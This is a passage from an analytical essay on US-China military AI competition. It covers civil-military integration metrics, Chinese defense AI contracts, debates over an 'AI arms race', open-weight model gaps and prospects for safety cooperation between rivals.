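Ding took up that condition in an April 2025 working paper on civil-military integration. He tracked four channels between the defense and civilian sides of an economy: private companies doing defense work, defense inventors building on civilian research, defense laboratories licensing their patents, and public money for small companies' research. He used the Soviet Union as a test case. Secrecy cut its enormous defense industry off from the civilian economy, a weakness that a count of its weapons research alone would miss. The United States' overall score is nearly three times China's.

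| | China | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private firms that do defense work | Under 0.1% | 1% |
| Civilian patents cited per defense patent | 2.9 | 9.3 |
| Licensing of defense laboratories' patents | Near parity | Near parity |
| Annual funding for small-company research | About $250 million | $4 billion |

The near parity is in licensing, which should help the PLA least with AI because it moves inventions out of defense laboratories, while the PLA mainly needs to bring commercial AI in. Patent citations track that inward flow but are harder to compare. American law requires applicants to disclose the earlier inventions they know of, which makes American citation lists longer, so some of the gap may come from this rule unless both sets of patents went through the same office. The gap in private firms is the largest of the non-financial ones, but the PLA does not need most firms,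 and one in a thousand can still be a lot in a country of China's size.

The funding comparison needs the most care. Ding starts with $17.5 billion a year on the Chinese side and takes 25 percent of it three times over:

$17.5 billion × 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25 ≈ $270 million

He rounds this to $250 million. The percentages are multiplied together, so small changes in them have large effects on the result. If each were 50 percent, the result would be about $2.2 billion, eight times higher.

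The American $4 billion comes from the Small Business Innovation Research program, under which every federal agency with a large budget for outside research must by law set aside a share for small companies. The Defense Department contributes roughly half, and much of the rest comes from civilian agencies such as the National Institutes of Health. Some of that civilian money supports technology with military uses, but grants for products such as cancer tests do not count as civil-military integration. Counting only the Pentagon's half reduces the American advantage from about fifteen to one to about seven to one. The advantage would disappear if each of Ding's three percentages were close to 50. The United States probably does spend more, but the ratio is not a reliable measure of how much more.

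Ding concedes that much of his Chinese data predates the military-civil fusion drive. This is a serious limitation, because the low score may reflect the problem that Xi's government set out to fix. The Soviet test is also limited, because the Soviet Union had the weakness Ding is looking for and still put the first satellite into orbit and matched the United States in nuclear weapons. Poor integration made Soviet military power expensive and uneven, but it was still a threat.

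### Compulsion, contracts and silence

Emily Weinstein, who has studied China's technology policy at CSET, objects that Beijing can compel companies to help rather than wait for them to volunteer. Ding answers that compulsion destroys the trust on which cooperation depends. Weinstein's point is strongest for an emergency. A government can seize a finished product, a data set or a ship, and in a war over Taiwan it presumably would. It is much harder to order a company's best engineers to spend three years on a problem that officers cannot fully describe to them, so Ding's point is strongest for the slow work of building AI into an army.

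*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examines 2,857 notices of AI-related defense contracts that China awarded in 2023 and 2024. The notices, which CSET collected, name the organizations that won the work. Established defense suppliers lead, as Ding would expect, but the team found that newer vendors and research institutions also play "a consequential role". One satellite navigation company won contracts for virtual drone training and for displaying marine data, according to the Daily Excelsior.

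This makes it hard to argue that the PLA is cut off from civilian AI. It does not overturn Ding's comparison, because McFaul and colleagues did not count American contracts in the same way, and a contract award does not show that the product worked or that soldiers use it. People who wrote about the findings often went further. Defense One's *The big threat left out of Xi's parade* (2025), published the week of Beijing's September parade, suggested that small AI companies might be China's most important new military asset. The notices are strongest as evidence of ambition, and McFaul kept to that in an interview quoted by CSET, calling the "sheer ambition" of the projects surprising.

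Beijing has meanwhile dropped the phrase "military-civil fusion" from major public documents. It appeared at least ten times in the Five-Year Plan issued in 2016 but not at all in the plan for 2021 to 2025, according to The Wire China (2024). Ho noted in *Has China gone into stealth mode with its military-civil fusion plans?* that the phrase also disappeared from the premier's annual report to the legislature, where it had appeared since 2014. Ryan Martinson of the US Naval War College argues in The Diplomat (*The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion*, 2026) that Beijing kept pursuing fusion but stopped naming it because it had become a major irritant in relations with Washington.

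The contract notices support Martinson, since the PLA was still hiring newer vendors years after the phrase left the Five-Year Plan. American officials evidently agree with him. On June 8, 2026, the Pentagon put Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD on its list of companies that support fusion, according to *Updated Pentagon List Targets China's Military-Civil Fusion Program* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. The listing reflects the Pentagon's view of these companies but doesn't measure how much the PLA gets from them. Martinson's evidence that the policy persists doesn't refute Ding's case, which is about results, because a government can pursue a policy for years and still get less from its companies than a rival does.

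## Whether the United States and China are in an AI arms race

A Google search for "AI arms race" turned up fewer than 300 results before 2016 and more than 50,000 by November 2018, according to *Beyond the AI Arms Race* (Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding, 2018). People use the phrase to make at least three claims, any one of which could be true without the other two. Some mean that the two militaries are building AI weapons in response to each other. Others mean that the United States would let China win by slowing down. Many assume that AI development has a finish line, so the first country to cross it will keep its advantage.

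### AI weapons and military budgets

Heather Roff, then a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argued in 2019 that the phrase "AI arms race" is inaccurate because countries are competing to research and adopt AI across whole economies, which "is not really an arms race". *Dealing realistically with the artificial intelligence revolution* (Mecklin, 2019) quotes her warning that military framing could also lead governments to adopt policies that escalate the rivalry and make war more likely. Roff is right about AI as a whole, but a broad economic contest can include an arms race. Before the First World War, Britain and Germany competed in steel and chemicals and also raced to build battleships.

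In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre of CNAS tested the military part of the question separately, using a definition by the political scientist Michael Wallace. Wallace defined an arms race as two or more countries of roughly comparable strength increasing military spending abnormally fast at the same time, because of pressure from each other and not for domestic reasons. He put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 percent. Scharre thought the United States and China arguably met the conditions about rivalry and strength, but not the one about spending. Bloomberg Government had counted $5 billion of AI research and development in the Pentagon's 2020 budget, or about 0.7 percent of the total.

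That figure is a share, while Wallace's test is about growth, and a small share can grow quickly. The Pentagon's AI request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, on a narrower count than Bloomberg's, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The yearly growth is

(1.8 ÷ 0.8)^(1/3) ≈ 1.31

or about 31 percent, well above Wallace's line. But Wallace drew his line for whole military budgets, and there Scharre's conclusion still holds. China's announced defense budget rose by 7.2 percent in 2025. The White House did ask for 13 percent more for defense in fiscal 2026, but Wallace's definition requires both countries to speed up, and AI accounts for little of the American total. Scharre later told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that AI makes up roughly 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget. He called the contest an "adoption competition",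 which is close to Ding's argument about diffusion capacity.

Money is a poor measure of AI weapons because, unlike battleships, the software that turns cheap drones into a swarm may cost very little. It makes more sense to ask whether each country is building AI weapons in response to the other. Both are, even if their budgets don't qualify as an arms race. PLA buyers have asked for ways around American strengths at sea and in space. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, a program to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years, and said it was meant to overcome China's advantage in mass.

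Scharre calls this a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to feel safer make others less safe. He worries that if one side hands decisions to machines to act faster, the other will have to do the same, although both would rather keep people in control. High-speed trading has already caused "flash crashes" in financial markets, but regulators can halt trading, and war has no equivalent regulator.

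Scharre also fears that militaries will skimp on testing to get AI into service first. His example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, the program ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect. That effect later caused a crash that killed 19 people. He therefore advises governments not to talk of an "AI arms race", in case rivals take it as a reason to cut corners. But the Osprey's program manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign rival, so competition with China would add to pressure that the Pentagon already creates for itself.

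### Whether slowing down would put China ahead

Schmidt forecast in 2017 that China would catch up with the United States in AI by 2020, surpass it by 2025 and dominate the AI industries by 2030. Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who once ran Google China, made a fuller case in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*. Lee thought most of the difficult research was finished, so what would now matter most was data and ambitious entrepreneurs, and he thought China had plenty of both.

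Zwetsloot and colleagues liked Lee's account of Chinese companies but thought he overrated China's chances. They argued that AI was still advancing through small and medium-sized innovations, which favored labs that did basic research. They also noted that China's $150 billion semiconductor fund had invested only $12 billion since 2014. In their view, exaggerating China's strength encouraged zero-sum thinking, and a return to Cold War habits might lead to the early use of accident-prone weapons. They were right about research, since American labs went on to build the first powerful large language models, and China had not taken the lead by the end of 2025.

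Toner and Ding returned to the subject with Jenny Xiao when Congress was considering AI rules. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had told the Senate in May 2023 that regulation might slow American companies enough for China to pass them. In *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) replied that Congress could regulate AI without China taking the lead, because Chinese language models trailed by "years, not months". Chinese researchers had told them that the gap was at least two or three years.

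Much of their evidence concerned hype. WuDao 2.0, a Beijing model from 2021, had ten times as many parameters (the numbers that determine how a model processes information) as OpenAI's GPT-3, but only because its builders had combined several models. Baidu launched Ernie Bot with prerecorded examples. The authors found 17 Chinese models built with Nvidia chips and three built with Chinese ones. They also expected censorship to hold companies back, because developers could not precisely control what a chatbot said about forbidden subjects. Draft rules would have made developers verify that their training data was true. The authors thought such rules could seriously impede Chinese firms, though they allowed that Chinese AI "may yet turn a corner".

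*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares closed models, which their makers keep private, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best closed models are American and the best open-weight ones are Chinese, so the gap between them is a fair guide to the gap between the countries. For each open-weight model, Raschka finds the date when a publicly available closed model first matched its score. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, was 130 days behind.

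If Chinese labs were two or three years behind in mid-2023, they covered 39 to 51 months of progress in about 19 months, at least twice as fast as the leaders had. Followers may be able to do that because they know what has already worked, but in that case a gap of years never offered the protection that Toner and colleagues thought it did. Or the gap may have been smaller than they had heard.

Several groups have measured it since. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks general ability in *Open-weight models* and cybersecurity in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did its own tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

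| Source | Ability | How far open-weight models trailed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 months |

The leading open-weight model in Raschka's comparison is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3, simply because 29 days had passed. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, which matters more to an army than general test scores do. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, found the Chinese model GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models. These comparisons leave out unreleased models, so the real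 American lead could be larger.

"Years, not months" is now wrong, but China has still not surged ahead, and Toner and colleagues were right that its labs would be short of computing power. They were wrong about regulation, but in a way that supports their policy argument. Since 2023, developers of public chatbots in China have had to test them with thousands of sensitive questions and get "correct" answers to at least 90 percent. Some companies waited months for approval and others gave up on generative AI. Yet Sheehan (2026), in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, points out that China largely caught up while it had the most burdensome AI rules in the world. He credits researchers, capital and computing power, not the rules, and thinks American companies have since regained some of their edge because they have more money and chips.

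China's experience shows that a country can regulate AI heavily and stay competitive. It is less informative about a halt in development, because most of the Chinese rules concern what a model may output, and companies remain free to train stronger models. If American labs stopped for six months while Chinese labs kept up their pace, China would catch up in about three months, according to Raschka's figures. Toner and colleagues answered this argument in 2023 by comparing Chinese labs to a cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream, who slows down when the leaders do.

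Chinese labs may now benefit less from following American ones. American companies accuse Chinese labs of distillation, or training a model on a better model's answers, and strengthened their defenses against it in 2026. Moonshot still released Kimi K3.1 Pro after two quiet months. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a Chinese commentary, She Zongming (2026) takes the release as proof that Chinese models do not depend entirely on distillation. One release is weak evidence, since Moonshot could have collected the answers before the defenses were strengthened. Nobody knows how fast Chinese labs would improve if no one were ahead of them.

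The claim has already affected American policy. In May 2026, Trump canceled an order on AI security hours before the signing ceremony. "We're leading China," he told reporters, adding that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. According to Sheehan, the order he signed two weeks later created a voluntary program in which the government tests powerful models 30 days before release, down from 90 in the earlier version. A 90-day wait before every release would have used up most of the American lead in public models. It would have reduced the lead in real capability much less, because the labs could have kept training new models during the wait.

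### The finish line

A three-month lead matters a great deal if AI development has a finish line. The usual argument for one is that a system as capable as a human researcher could improve AI by itself, so the first country to build it would keep extending its lead. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like" program to race to AGI. Arbel and Tokson (2026) note in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the White House called its July 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race".

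The Manhattan Project gives little reason to expect a lasting lead in AI. The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. AI developers have so far kept their advantages for much less than four years. Chinese labs can copy a good part of an American advance within months if the accusations of distillation are true, and otherwise they can get there by themselves.

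If AI were already speeding up its own development in a way that favored the leader, the gap should be growing. Estimates put it at about three months in both October 2025 and December 2026, although they use different indexes. This is evidence against a runaway lead so far, but it can't rule one out, because the effect might only begin once AI does most of the research. It might also begin inside a company, with models that outsiders can't measure.

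Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, has worked on the effects of AI race rhetoric since 2018, when he and Stephen Cave published *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They argued that such rhetoric can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it breeds suspicion and makes it harder for rivals to discuss safety. They also argued that a real race would add pressure to cut corners, and that winning it would concentrate power in the winner's hands. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), ÓhÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence of a Chinese government sprint toward superintelligence, and that Americans might provoke one by assuming it was already under way.

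China's published policy supports his view, since the AI Plus plan sets targets for adoption, not AGI. But "fiction" is too strong a word, because some people in China do want AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said his company's goal is AGI, and Rong and Hu urged the PLA to make it a priority. It is also hard to test whether American talk provoked a Chinese response, because Washington restricted chip exports in the same years, and that alone gave Beijing good reason to respond.

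Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, doubts that winning an AI race is worthwhile. She argues that going fast isn't clearly good even for a purely selfish country, because the first country to build a very powerful system may be the first to suffer if the builders cannot control it.

### Safety cooperation between rivals

Ding instead proposes that rivals help each other avoid accidents while they keep competing. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), he studied when countries share technology that prevents accidental or unauthorized nuclear explosions. The United States gave the Soviet Union basic versions of this technology between 1961 and 1963, around the time of the Cuban missile crisis. More complex versions require know-how that scientists can pass on only by working together, and the scientists must trust each other enough to do this without revealing secrets about their weapons.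 American and Russian scientists managed this from 1994 to 2007.

The precedent for China is worse. In the 1990s the United States withheld complex nuclear safety technology from China, when it saw China as less of a rival than it does now. The successful exchange with Russia began only after the Cold War. If AI follows the same pattern, the United States and China could agree fairly easily on simple measures, such as warning each other about accidents. Joint work on testing advanced models would be much harder, because engineers might have to show each other how their systems work.

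In *Machine Failing* (2024), Ding examines how software contributed to the US Navy's shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988, Patriot missile attacks on friendly forces in 2003 and the collision of the destroyer USS McCain in 2017. He traces such accidents to decisions that contractors made years or decades earlier, often with little input from the people who would use the software. This makes the PLA's habit of giving suppliers three to six months to deliver prototypes look risky, if the prototypes ever reach combat units. But Ding's cases are all American, and they suggest that armed forces can buy dangerous software even without the pressure of an arms race.

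China has a remarkable safety record in civil aviation and nuclear power, although many analysts expect it to be the source of the next major technological accident. In a 2026 paper, Ding and Dennis Li give international industry associations some of the credit for that record. When one company's accident hurts the reputation of all, the others have a reason to help the weakest improve. The associations also shield members from public shaming. AI companies may fit this pattern less well, because they compete for the same customers and can gain from a rival's embarrassment. Armies have no such association, so the idea would apply mainly to civilian AI.

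Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and the Chinese account said AI should stay "always under human control". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. Two years earlier, Biden and Xi had made a narrower promise in writing that humans would keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

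In September 2026, Washington announced a regular AI dialogue with Beijing and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Ding's nuclear research suggests that rivals can manage this simple kind of cooperation, since a government can warn that a system has failed without explaining how it was built. The channel will be useful only if both sides report failures that embarrass them.
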